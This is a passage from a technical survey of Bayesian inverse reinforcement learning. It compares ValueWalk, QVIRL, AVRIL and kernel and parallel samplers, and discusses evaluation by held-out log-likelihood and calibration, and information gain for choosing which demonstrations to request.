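Ramachandran and Amir also dropped the sum over actions from the likelihood, which causes a separate problem. Of the eight reward functions for the corridor, one gives a reward of 0 in every cell and another gives a reward of 1 in every cell. Both describe a person who presses buttons at random, but without the sum, a single press makes the second e¹⁰, or 22,026, times as probable as the first. An observer who runs PolicyWalk should therefore use the full likelihood. The theorem still holds with the full likelihood, though with different constants, because small rewards keep the range of the log posterior bounded, and the result by Applegate and Kannan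 applies to any shape within a bounded range.

Ramachandran and Amir ran the algorithm on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They compared its samples with the true distribution of rewards only on small problems, such as one with 16 states.

### Sampling values instead of rewards

Most of PolicyWalk's time goes into planning. Recent methods avoid this by treating the optimal Q-values as the unknowns and computing the rewards from them:

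R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the average over next states s′ of the largest Q(s′, b)).

In the corridor, pressing right in the middle cell has a Q-value of 9 and leads to the right cell, whose best Q-value is 10. The reward in the middle cell is therefore 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. In the right cell it is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. To compute Q-values from rewards instead, value iteration starts from zero and repeats the Bellman update until the values converge. For the right cell, it takes 66 rounds to get within 0.01 of the correct value of 10.

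*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduces a sampler called ValueWalk that uses this asymmetry. For each proposed table of Q-values, the sampler computes the rewards in one step and evaluates their prior probability. It computes the likelihood of the demonstrations directly from the Q-values. It also uses a determinant to correct for the change of variable, as we did when comparing the peaks of the two densities.

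The paper reports that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference in practice, and its version for continuous states omits it. Omitting it could still matter in some problems, since the determinant differs tenfold between two groups of reward functions in the corridor.

Each of these calculations is short, and replacing the hard maximum with a soft one makes it smooth, so the sampler can also compute the gradient of the log posterior. The sampler is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses this gradient to propose distant points that still have a good chance of being accepted.

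The table gives the time in seconds needed to produce one effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent draw. The middle row shows PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in place of its random walk.

| Method | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
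| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, the better sampler alone makes PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and working with Q-values gives a further 24-fold speedup. At these rates, 1,000 effective samples take ValueWalk 13 minutes and the original PolicyWalk nearly three days. The two methods produced matching posteriors on the smallest grid, so the speedup does not make the posterior average less accurate.

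A table cannot hold Q-values for continuous states, so ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function, such as a neural network, that computes them. It then evaluates the rewards, and hence the prior, only at a chosen set of states and actions. If the observer does not know the transition probabilities, ValueWalk can estimate the average over next states with a simulator or, more crudely, from the single next state in the recorded data. The recorded state gives the exact average if each action in a given state has only one possible outcome.

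A more principled option is to infer the transition probabilities together with the Q-values. The transition probabilities then no longer cancel from the posterior, so the likelihood has to include the probability of each observed transition.

Training on three standard control tasks took between 2 and 19 hours. Afterwards, choosing an action took less than a millisecond. The samples give the averaged prediction directly, but the apprentice in these experiments instead took the action with the highest median Q-value. At the junction, the medians are 0 for Left, 10 for Right and 7 for Middle, so this apprentice would go Right, like the MAP policy.

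### Fitting a Gaussian over Q-values

QVIRL, the August 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues, also works with Q-values but replaces sampling with variational inference, which approximates the posterior by adjusting the parameters of a simple distribution, in this case a Gaussian. A neural network takes a state and an action and returns the mean and standard deviation of the optimal Q-value, along with a short vector. The closer the vectors of two state-action pairs, the more strongly their Q-values correlate.

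To compare the implied rewards with the prior, QVIRL needs the distribution of the largest Q-value in the next state. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it with a method Clark published in 1961. The method replaces the maximum of two actions' Q-values with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, then repeats the step with that Gaussian and the next action's Q-value until it has included every action.

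A simpler alternative uses the Q-value of the action with the highest mean. For two independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true maximum has a mean of 0.56, while the simpler rule gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the rule would therefore overestimate the previous step's reward by 0.51. Bajgar and colleagues found that the rule works well in most cases, because one action is usually clearly the best.

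The likelihood requires the Boltzmann probability of each action, averaged over the Gaussian. There is no exact formula for this average, so QVIRL uses an approximation by Lu, Ie and Sha:

p(a | s, D) ≈ 1 / Σ exp(−β (μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + 3β² v_ab / π²)).

The sum runs over all actions b, including a itself, for which the term is 1. Here μ_a and μ_b are the means of Q(s, a) and Q(s, b), and v_ab is the variance of Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

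Suppose there are two actions, β = 1, and the first is better by 2 on average. The table shows the first action's predicted probability and the exact average for different amounts of uncertainty about the difference.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Formula | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Uncertainty moves the prediction towards one half because the Boltzmann curve flattens out. If the difference is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average to 0.74. Raising the difference from 2 to 4 adds only 0.10 to the probability, while lowering it from 2 to 0 subtracts 0.38.

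The correlation between the Q-values matters as much as their spread. If each has a standard deviation of 5, the formula gives 0.62 when they are independent and 0.85 when their correlation is 0.98, because in the second case most of the uncertainty is shared by both values and does not affect the choice.

However, a Gaussian has only one peak, so it can distort the average when the hypotheses form separate groups. At the junction, the posterior means of the three Q-values are 4, 6 and 7. The table compares the true average with the predictions from a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances as the posterior.

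| Prediction | Left | Right | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the three hypotheses | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Exact average over the Gaussian | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| QVIRL's formula for the Gaussian | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The Gaussian allows for people who moderately like both paths, and they would go Middle. With three actions, the formula adds another error, enough to make Middle the most likely action and change the MAP policy. The kernel that QVIRL uses with its neural network allows only positive correlations, so it could not represent this Gaussian, in which Left and Right have a correlation of −1. A fitted distribution might instead settle near one of the peaks, which would make the average wrong by leaving out the other.

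QVIRL's training objective introduces a further approximation. It sums the logarithms of the averaged probabilities of the demonstrated actions, then subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fitted distribution over rewards is from the prior. Standard variational inference averages the logarithms instead. This difference changes the result even when the fitted distribution isn't restricted to a Gaussian. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand and give an observed action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The posterior probability of the first is 0.9, but the distribution that maximises QVIRL's objective gives it only 0.76. The objective therefore tends to underweight the evidence.

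These flaws can be small where the posterior has one broad peak. On 8 × 8 grids with Gaussian priors, QVIRL's posterior came close to the one that ValueWalk sampled. QVIRL's main advantage is that it can handle far larger states than samplers have managed. Bajgar and colleagues trained it on two Atari games, where each state was a stack of four screen images, or 28,224 pixel values.

Like ValueWalk, it can use known transition probabilities, a simulator or recorded transitions. It learns about rewards only where it has data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions from outside the demonstrations, for example from the apprentice's own trial runs. The method uses these transitions as information about the environment, not as expert choices. In continuous spaces, the user must also choose a weight for the divergence from the prior, so the width of the posterior depends partly on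 tuning.

### A distribution over rewards with a single Q-function

QVIRL's closest predecessor is AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar designed for cases where the observer has only recorded demonstrations and can neither simulate the environment nor act in it. AVRIL takes minutes to train. In their main example, intensive care, it used daily hospital records to learn when clinicians put patients on a ventilator or gave them antibiotics.

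AVRIL has two parts. One network gives a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance, for the reward of each state or state-action pair. Another gives a single Q-value for each action. A link between them requires that the reward implied by the Q-values,

Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′),

be reasonably probable under the reward distribution. Here s′ and a′ are the next state and the action the expert took there, so AVRIL does not need to find the best next action. A coefficient λ sets the strength of the link.

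AVRIL uses one Q-function for a whole distribution of rewards, which Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge is "theoretically suspect". Each reward function has its own optimal Q-values, so no single Q-function can represent them all. AVRIL predicts the expert's action by putting its one set of Q-values into the Boltzmann formula. If the Q-values of two actions differ by 2, AVRIL predicts the better action with probability 0.88, however uncertain the rewards are. Averaging the prediction over the possible rewards would move this probability towards one half.

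The reward variance is not a reliable measure of uncertainty either. If the implied reward exactly equals the mean of the reward distribution, the variance that maximises AVRIL's objective is 1 − λ times the prior variance for λ below 1, and it falls to zero at λ = 1. It does not depend on the number of demonstrations, because every additional visit to a state adds the same two terms, one pulling towards the prior and the other towards the implied reward.

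On a 3 × 3 grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that the posterior was essentially the prior with λ = 0.1, while with λ = 0.5 its standard deviation was nearly zero in eight of the nine states. They used a modified version of AVRIL that applies the link to every state and action, which may be why the posterior collapsed at a λ below 1.

An observer can sample reward functions from AVRIL's posterior, plan for each one and average the resulting action probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues took the first two steps on small grids to get a distribution over Q-values. But averaging this way requires the transition probabilities and the repeated planning that AVRIL avoids, and the average can be no better than the posterior the samples come from.

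### Kernel estimates and parallel sampling

Another way to avoid planning is to learn the likelihood from examples. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the observer has demonstrations from several earlier tasks with known reward functions. It estimates how an expert with a new reward function R would behave by averaging the behaviour in those tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose rewards are close to R and smoothing over similar states and actions. A sampler then explores the posterior without computing Q-values.

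The estimated behaviour is always a mixture of what the earlier experts did. The method therefore cannot represent an expert who acts unlike all of them, and its convergence proof requires earlier tasks that cover the space of reward functions. The experiment on a 2 × 2 grid used only two earlier tasks.

Kernel estimates also need far more data as the number of unknown rewards grows. On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 unknown rewards, the posterior mean had errors in some states. For larger problems, Mandyam and colleagues describe the reward with a few weights, such as two on a 10 × 10 grid and three in a sepsis treatment simulator with 46 measurements per patient.

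The method estimates the joint probability of a state and an action, so the states an expert visits also count as evidence. To predict an action in a given state, the observer has to divide this probability by its sum over all actions in that state before averaging.

Another option is to keep the planning but divide it among processors. Katupilla and Lakshminath did this with their sampler, which groups trajectories by reward function. Each processor updates its share of the trajectories, and the program merges the results after every pass. With eight processors, 100 passes took 8.6 seconds instead of 41.2. With sixteen, they took 10.3 seconds, because the added coordination took more time than the extra processors saved.

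The merging step made the grouping less accurate. It treats two groups as the same only if their reward weights agree to within a millionth, but each processor changes the weights independently, so copies of one group soon count as different groups. The grouping score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.80 with one processor to 0.14 with eight, while the rewards stayed about as accurate. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose letting a single process update the weights. An observer who only wants averaged predictions can more simply run complete samplers in parallel and pool their predictions, since the average does not depend on how each sampler labels its groups.

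### Rewards for language models

Text generation fits the same framework. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one), which fully determines the next state. In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2024) apply AVRIL to this setting. They add two outputs to a language model, one for the Q-value of every possible next token and one for the mean and standard deviation of the reward at each token. They train the model on examples of good answers or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

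One use of the result is to train a larger model by reinforcement learning. That step maximises the expected reward, so it uses the means and discards the standard deviations. This is enough if the apprentice only needs a high expected return, as the argument for the mean-reward policy showed, but a cautious objective would need the standard deviations. Cai and colleagues also train a language model directly with the same objective. In both cases the final model is a single policy whose token probabilities are not an average over reward functions.

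*X-KD* (Cai and Yuan, 2026) uses AVRIL for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. It adds AVRIL's two reward terms to the usual imitation loss to keep the student's implied rewards consistent with a learned distribution over the teacher's rewards. It uses this distribution only during training. As in the alignment method, the finished student predicts from one set of parameters.

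### Which method suits which problem

An observer with a short list of hypotheses should enumerate them. For a general reward function on a grid of about 100 states, ValueWalk can sample the posterior without assuming it has a particular shape. QVIRL is the practical choice for images and other large state spaces if one Gaussian can describe the uncertainty. AVRIL is quick to train, but an observer who needs predictions averaged over the posterior should not rely on it.

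| Method | Size of problem shown | Must the transition probabilities be known? | Is the action prediction averaged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 8 reward functions in the corridor | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| PolicyWalk | 10 to 1,000 states | Yes | Yes, if the observer keeps the samples |
| ValueWalk | Grids of up to 144 states; control tasks with up to 8 numbers per state | No, simulated or recorded transitions are enough | Yes, over samples |
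| QVIRL | 8 × 8 grids to Atari screens with 28,224 pixel values | No, simulated or recorded transitions are enough | Yes, approximately, over a Gaussian |
| AVRIL | Intensive-care records; control tasks with up to 8 numbers per state | No | No |
| Kernel density estimation | 2 × 2 to 10 × 10 grids; sepsis simulator with 46 measurements | Not for the posterior, but it needs earlier tasks with known rewards | Possible from the samples, after dividing by the total over actions |
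| Parallel Gibbs sampling | 100 states, 20 trajectories | Yes | Possible from the samples, but the merging step distorts the groups |
| Alignment method of Cai and colleagues | Language model with 7 billion parameters | Known automatically | No |
| Distillation method of Cai and Yuan | Students with 77 to 780 million parameters | Known automatically | No |

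## Testing the predictions

Someone deciding whether to trust such a system can check how well it predicts actions it has not seen, whether its stated uncertainty is right, how close its posterior is to a trusted one, and how much reward an apprentice earns by using the system. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### What to measure

The most direct test is to hold some demonstrations out of training and compute the average log probability that the method assigns to the expert's actions in them. This score, the held-out log-likelihood, is the negative of the log loss, so higher is better and 0 is perfect. If the prior and the expert model are right, averaging predictions over the posterior gives the best expected score. A uniform guess among four actions scores −1.39, and reporting such a baseline makes other scores easier to interpret.

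Accuracy, the share of actions predicted correctly, does not penalise overconfidence. Suppose two methods each predict the expert's choice between two actions correctly 80% of the time. One always assigns its predicted action a probability of 0.8, and the other 0.999. The average natural log of the probability assigned to the expert's actual choice is −0.50 for the first method and −1.38 for the second. The second score is worse than the −0.69 from assigning each action a probability of 0.5.

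A method is calibrated if its 90 per cent credible intervals contain the expert's true action probability 90 per cent of the time. Each sampled reward function gives its own probability for an action, and the interval spans the middle 90 per cent of these probabilities. At the junction, the averaged prediction for Left is 0.381, but the interval runs from 0.00004 to 0.953. The tester can check whether the intervals contain the true probabilities in a simulation, where those probabilities are known. They are unknown for a human expert, so the tester can only check, for instance, whether about 70 per cent of the actions predicted with probability 0.7 occurred.

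Testing predictions at one level of confidence is not enough. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), which covers experiments for identifying the few important factors among many, reports that its 95 per cent intervals for main effects contained the true value 92 to 93 per cent of the time once the method had identified the right factors. Narrower intervals missed more often when the signal was weak, because the prior pulled the estimates towards zero.

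*Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) uses simulation-based calibration to check all levels together. The tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, samples the posterior, and counts how many samples lie below the true value. Over many repetitions, every count should be equally common. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value falls below or above nearly all the samples too often. This check catches errors in the computation but not a wrong expert model, because the simulated expert always follows the model.

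Calibration alone is little evidence that an observer has learned from the demonstrations. If the true rewards come from the prior, an observer who ignores the demonstrations and reports the prior is perfectly calibrated.

On small problems, the tester can compare a fast method's predictions with those of a slow sampler. The total variation distance between two predictions is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. At the junction, the total variation distance between the averaged prediction and the MAP plug-in is 0.57. The tester needs to check the sampler before using it for comparison. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses R̂, a statistic that compares the variation between separate runs with the variation within them and is close to 1 when the runs agree. On the smallest grid, R̂ was at most 1.01 for every reward.

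Finally, the tester can let an apprentice act and add up its reward under the true reward function. A high total does not show that the apprentice predicts well. Suppose a person always walks clockwise round a table, and the anticlockwise route is equally short. An apprentice that gives anticlockwise a probability of 99 per cent, and takes that route, earns the full reward but gets a log score of −4.6 for predicting the person's choice. Accurate prediction does not guarantee a high reward either. In the ring road example, the policy that matched the driver at the most exits earned nothing.

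### Which demonstrations to hold out

Successive steps of a trajectory are often nearly identical. If the tester holds out individual actions at random, most of them will fall between two actions the method has trained on, and a method that memorises will score well. The tester should hold out whole trajectories instead. For their two medium-sized tasks, Bajgar and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories and used 800 for training, 100 for evaluation during development and 100 for the final test. They divided the training trajectories into ten sets so that repeated runs learned from different data.

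In the Tetris study by Singh and colleagues, the training and test moves for the most skilful simulated player came from a single game. The test for that player therefore measures how well the method predicts the rest of a game, which is easier than predicting a new game if the boards stay similar.

New trajectories mostly pass through states that already appear in the demonstrations. To test whether the inferred rewards generalise, an observer should also report the score separately for states that don't. In those states, behavioural cloning has the least evidence, and the reward hypotheses are most likely to disagree.

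### QVIRL on 100 small grids

The August 2026 evaluation of QVIRL, which fits a Gaussian over Q-values, includes states where the expert demonstrated no action. Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8 × 8 grids, in which the agent can stay or move in four directions and one action in ten is random. They drew each state's reward from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. For each grid, a simulated Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps each, which left at least 39 of the 64 states without a demonstrated action. As a reference for comparison, they drew 5,000 posterior samples with ValueWalk.

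To help AVRIL, the earlier variational method with a single Q-function, the researchers let it use the transition probabilities and chose its coefficient λ on ten separate grids to bring it as close as possible to the reference. They planned for rewards sampled from its posterior, so its intervals for action probabilities also reflect a spread of reward functions.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
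|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Total variation distance from ValueWalk's predictions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The distance in the fourth row is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move on average, in units of reward, to turn one posterior into the other.

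QVIRL is well calibrated and AVRIL is badly overconfident. But the prior alone would have contained 90 per cent of the true rewards, with an average log density of −2.52 at the true reward. The reference posterior's log density is only about 0.09 nats per state higher, because 25 actions reveal little about 64 rewards. QVIRL's good coverage mainly shows that it keeps the prior's uncertainty where the data do not reduce it. AVRIL's log density is far below the prior's, so an observer using AVRIL would have described the rewards better by ignoring the demonstrations.

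The last row matters most for predicting actions, and QVIRL performs much worse on it than on the others. A distance of 0.21 results from giving an action a probability of 0.50 when the reference probability is 0.71. AVRIL's predictions are only slightly further from the reference, despite its poor reward posterior. The comparison doesn't include the log-likelihood of held-out actions on these grids, which would measure how much these differences affect predictive accuracy.

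The conditions were also favourable, because QVIRL was given the transition probabilities, the value of β and the distribution of the rewards. The grids departed from its assumptions only in that the 10% of states with the highest rewards always ended the episode, as did some randomly chosen states, and the prior did not account for this.

### Mean-reward and risk-averse apprentices

Bajgar and colleagues also tested the mean-reward policy and the risk-averse CVaR policy from each posterior. They scaled the returns so that, under the true reward, a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy 100. In the last two columns, they evaluate the policies under ValueWalk's posterior.

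| Policy | Return under the true reward | Expected return under the posterior | Average over the worst tenth (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean reward | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
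| Random | 0.0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

QVIRL's mean-reward apprentice came within five points of the reference, while AVRIL's did worse than acting at random. QVIRL's more cautious CVaR policy lowered expected return by 17 points and raised the return in the worst tenth by only 0.7, well within the standard error of about 3. Bajgar and colleagues interpret QVIRL's gap to ValueWalk in the worst tenth as a sign that QVIRL captures the tails of the posterior less well than its mean.

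The truly optimal policy scores poorly under the posterior because it passes through states that the demonstrations provide almost no information about. Some plausible reward functions give those states low rewards, so an apprentice who knows only the demonstrations has good reason to avoid them.

Comparing the first two columns also tests calibration. If the model is right, an apprentice's expected return should equal its actual return, averaged over many grids. ValueWalk's mean-reward apprentice has an expected return of 112 but an actual return of 75. The scaling may account for some of this gap, since it divides by a quantity that depends on the true rewards. The terminal states probably contribute too. The expected return includes the possibility of finding a state with a very high reward and staying there, but in these grids the best states end the episode after giving their reward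 once.

### From Lunar Lander to Atari

The two medium-sized tasks have no reference posterior. Lunar Lander requires the agent to land a spacecraft using eight measurements and four actions, and Highway requires it to drive quickly through traffic without crashing. QVIRL reached expert-like returns with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs. It also gave held-out actions a high likelihood after a single demonstration, when AVRIL, behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, which fits a single Q-function, were still overfitting. Bajgar and colleagues also tested an ensemble of IQ-Learn models to see whether training several copies would bring the same benefit.

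For the Atari games, every method learned from 20 demonstrations, with five more per game held out to score the predictions.

| Method | Pong: return | Pong: log-likelihood | Space Invaders: return | Space Invaders: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

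In Pong, three methods play almost equally well, but their log-likelihoods differ by more than 12. AVRIL plays worst but has the second-best log-likelihood, though with a standard error of 3.8. The two measures can diverge this much partly because the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is far away. If the expert then chooses almost at random, it loses nothing, but a method that confidently predicts one direction will often be wrong.

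Bajgar and colleagues do not give the unit of these log-likelihoods. If they are averages per action, like those for the smaller tasks, all four methods did worse than a uniform guess among the six joystick actions, which scores −1.79. QVIRL would then be much less overconfident than the other three methods, but still a poor predictor of this expert.

The table cannot show how much QVIRL gains by averaging, because the methods differ in more than whether their log-likelihoods come from averaged or point predictions. They also differ in their training objectives and in the information built into them before training. For example, QVIRL's prior for the Atari games compares image patches and their motion between frames, and the developers set its weights separately for each game.

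A simple control would be to soften the point predictions by multiplying the Q-values or the cloned policy's scores by a constant below one, chosen on separate trajectories. If behavioural cloning then predicted about as well as averaging over the posterior, most of the original gap would be due to overconfidence that a single constant can correct. Averaging should still have an advantage if it softens the predictions more in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones, which a single constant can't do.

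### One posterior, three predictions

To isolate the effect of averaging, a tester would have to score one posterior in three ways. The 8 × 8 grids would suit this well, because ValueWalk's samples already exist there. For each state, the tester would compute

- the average of the Boltzmann probabilities over all the samples
- the Boltzmann probabilities for the MAP reward
- the Boltzmann probabilities for the mean reward, after solving the planning problem for it.

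Every prediction would use the same prior, β and demonstrations. The tester should find the posterior's peak by optimisation, since even the best of 5,000 random samples may be far from it in 64 dimensions. The tester should also say whether the peak is over rewards or over values. The simulated expert's action probabilities are known, so the tester can compute the expected log loss in every state directly, without noise from sampled actions. Comparing the average with softened versions of the two plug-in predictions would show whether averaging does more than reduce confidence.

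No one seems to have published this experiment. Singh and colleagues came close, with posterior samples and a person's recorded moves. But they scored predictions by the share of moves predicted wrongly, which fell as the number of observed moves rose from 10 to 100. This score leaves out the probabilities, so it could not have revealed overconfidence even if they had also tried a point estimate. Šošić and colleagues also changed several things at once when they tested their subgoal model.

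### Comparisons of the peak with the mean

Two older sets of experiments hold the posterior fixed, but they compare the MAP reward with the mean reward, and neither reward gives a prediction averaged over the posterior. Choi and Kim used grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 squares, divided into regions with one unknown reward weight each. Moves failed 30% of the time, and the learner saw ten trajectories of 50 steps. The table shows how much value each policy lost compared with the expert's, averaged over ten data sets.

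| Grid and number of weights | Mean, uniform prior | Peak, uniform prior | Mean, Gaussian prior | Peak, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 weights | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32, 64 weights | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32, 256 weights | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Choi and Kim also ran grids with 576 and 1,024 weights, but they report those results only for the peak. They conclude that the peak was consistently better, both in value and in the accuracy of the weights. Their numbers support this for the Gaussian prior, the distribution they drew the weights from. With the uniform prior, the peak lost more value in one of the four cases, and its weights were further from the truth in all four.

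The results for the Gaussian prior are puzzling. If the prior and the expert model are right, the mean-reward policy has the lowest expected loss of all policies, so the peak should not do better every time. The expert in these tests followed its optimal policy and never made the mistakes that the Boltzmann model predicts. The sampler that estimated the mean may also have stopped too early, as it needed far more computing time to converge than the search for the peak. Either problem would make the mean do worse without showing that the peak summarizes a correct posterior better.

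Choi and Kim's second test was a car race with 3,150 states. For an expert who preferred low speeds, the MAP reward and the mean reward both led to the expert's policy. The MAP reward did better for an expert who preferred high speeds. That expert reached the goal in 20 steps on average, the apprentice with the MAP reward in 25, and the one with the mean reward in 33. The mean reward put too much weight on speed relative to the goal, so its apprentice spent longer driving fast round the track.

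The other experiments use Bayesian REX, from *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), which learns from ranked demonstrations instead of individual actions. The more total reward a trajectory has under a reward function, the more likely it is to be ranked above another. Checking a candidate reward function therefore requires no planning, and a laptop can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes. A single sample with the standard method would take more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on these games.

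An earlier version, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), reports scores in five Atari games for agents trained on the mean reward and agents trained on the MAP reward. The MAP agents scored clearly higher in Beam Rider (1,843 against 879) and Enduro (570 against 450), and slightly higher in Breakout (420 against 393) and Space Invaders (1,440 against 1,438). The mean-reward agent scored higher in Seaquest (967 against 571). Each score is an average over 30 games, which does not show how much the result would vary if the agent were trained again.

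The game scores in Breakout seem to depend on where training stopped, as well as on whether the agent was trained on the MAP reward or the mean reward. The paper evaluated an agent that never releases the ball, so it scores no points but survives until the emulator stops. Its expected return under the posterior was 6,256, compared with 2,030 for the agent trained on the MAP reward and 88 for the one trained on the mean reward. A policy's expected return equals its return under the mean reward, so the agent trained on the mean reward was far from optimal for that reward, at least by undiscounted total. If training had found the optimal policy, the agent would probably have played much worse.

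The idle agent also shows that a high expected return under a learned posterior cannot replace a test under the true reward. The fifth percentile of its return, −135, was a better warning sign because it was the lowest among the seven policies compared.

### When more demonstrations close the gap

The differences between methods are largest when data are scarce. In Lunar Lander, all the methods that Bajgar and colleagues tested reached expert returns with 15 demonstrations, and three demonstrations were enough in Highway. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ValueWalk and AVRIL also came close to the expert with 15 demonstrations on three control tasks.

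That paper also tracked how predictions on 100 held-out trajectories changed as the methods received more demonstrations. ValueWalk's log-likelihood rose and its predictions became more confident, as one would expect from a method that is learning, while AVRIL's predictions tended to become less confident. In Lunar Lander, AVRIL's predictions were very confident with the fewest demonstrations, but its log-likelihood was about −10, equivalent to giving every expert action a probability of 1 in 22,000, compared with −1.39 for a uniform guess.

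The junction example can serve as a small version of the missing experiment. The table shows the observer's expected log loss, in nats, when predicting the person's next trip after watching a given number of earlier trips.

| Trips observed | Average over the posterior | MAP reward | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 5.91 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

After two trips the choice of method hardly matters. The remaining 0.19 nats come from the person's own randomness, which no observer can predict.

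But the gap closes only where the demonstrations are informative. Suppose the person went Right both times, which practically rules out H1 but leaves H2 and H3 equally likely. At a second junction with two paths, H2 makes one path better by 10 and H3 makes the other better by 10. Averaging the predictions of H2 and H3 gives each path a probability of 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.69 nats. The mean reward gives the same prediction here. An observer who picks either H2 or H3 as the MAP reward has an expected loss of 5.0 nats, and watching more trips through the first junction will not reduce it.

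## Using disagreement to decide when to ask or be cautious

If an averaged prediction gives two actions about the same probability, the person may be choosing almost at random, or they may be quite predictable but the observer does not yet know what they want. Another demonstration helps only in the second case. A point estimate cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses only one reward function. With the full posterior, the observer can check whether each reward function gives the two actions similar probabilities, or whether some strongly favor one action while others strongly favor the other.

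### How much one more action would reveal

The check uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. The entropy of a prediction p is H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is also the expected log loss of an observer whose prediction is exactly right. The information that the expert's next action in state s would give about the reward function is

I(a; R | s, D) = H(p(a | s, D)) − Σ p(R | D) × H(p(a | s, R)).

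The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The second is the average of the entropies under each reward function, which measures the unpredictability that comes from the expert and would remain even if the observer knew the reward. The difference, called the expected information gain, is how much the entropy of the posterior over rewards will fall, on average, when the observer sees the action. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose which demonstrations to request. The paper also computes it for whole trajectories, since a person may find it easier to drive for a while in a simulator than to label unrelated snapshots.

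At the junction, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.83 nats, and the person's choice has an entropy of 0.19 nats under each hypothesis. Watching one more trip would therefore give 0.83 − 0.19 = 0.64 nats of information. The observer's total uncertainty about the three hypotheses is 1.09 nats. Most of what would remain after that trip is uncertainty between H2 and H3, which more trips through this junction cannot resolve.

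Suppose the person also passes three identical doors that lead to the same room. Every hypothesis gives each door a probability of 1/3, so the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1.10 nats, more than at the junction. But the average entropy under the hypotheses is also 1.10 nats, so the person's choice of door gives no information about which hypothesis is correct. An observer who asks wherever the averaged prediction is most uncertain would keep asking about the doors indefinitely.

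Bajgar and colleagues produced this failure in an experiment with a 2023 method by Kweon, Hwang and Park, which requests the trajectories along which the averaged predictions have the highest total entropy. On a grid with a "jail" cell that no action leads out of, the method requested a demonstration from the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Two methods that use information gain found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 versions of the grid. Šošić and colleagues found that asking where predictions were most uncertain did speed up learning, but their simulated expert made mistakes equally often in every state, so the differences in uncertainty between states probably came mostly from the posterior.

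### Three other rules for choosing a question

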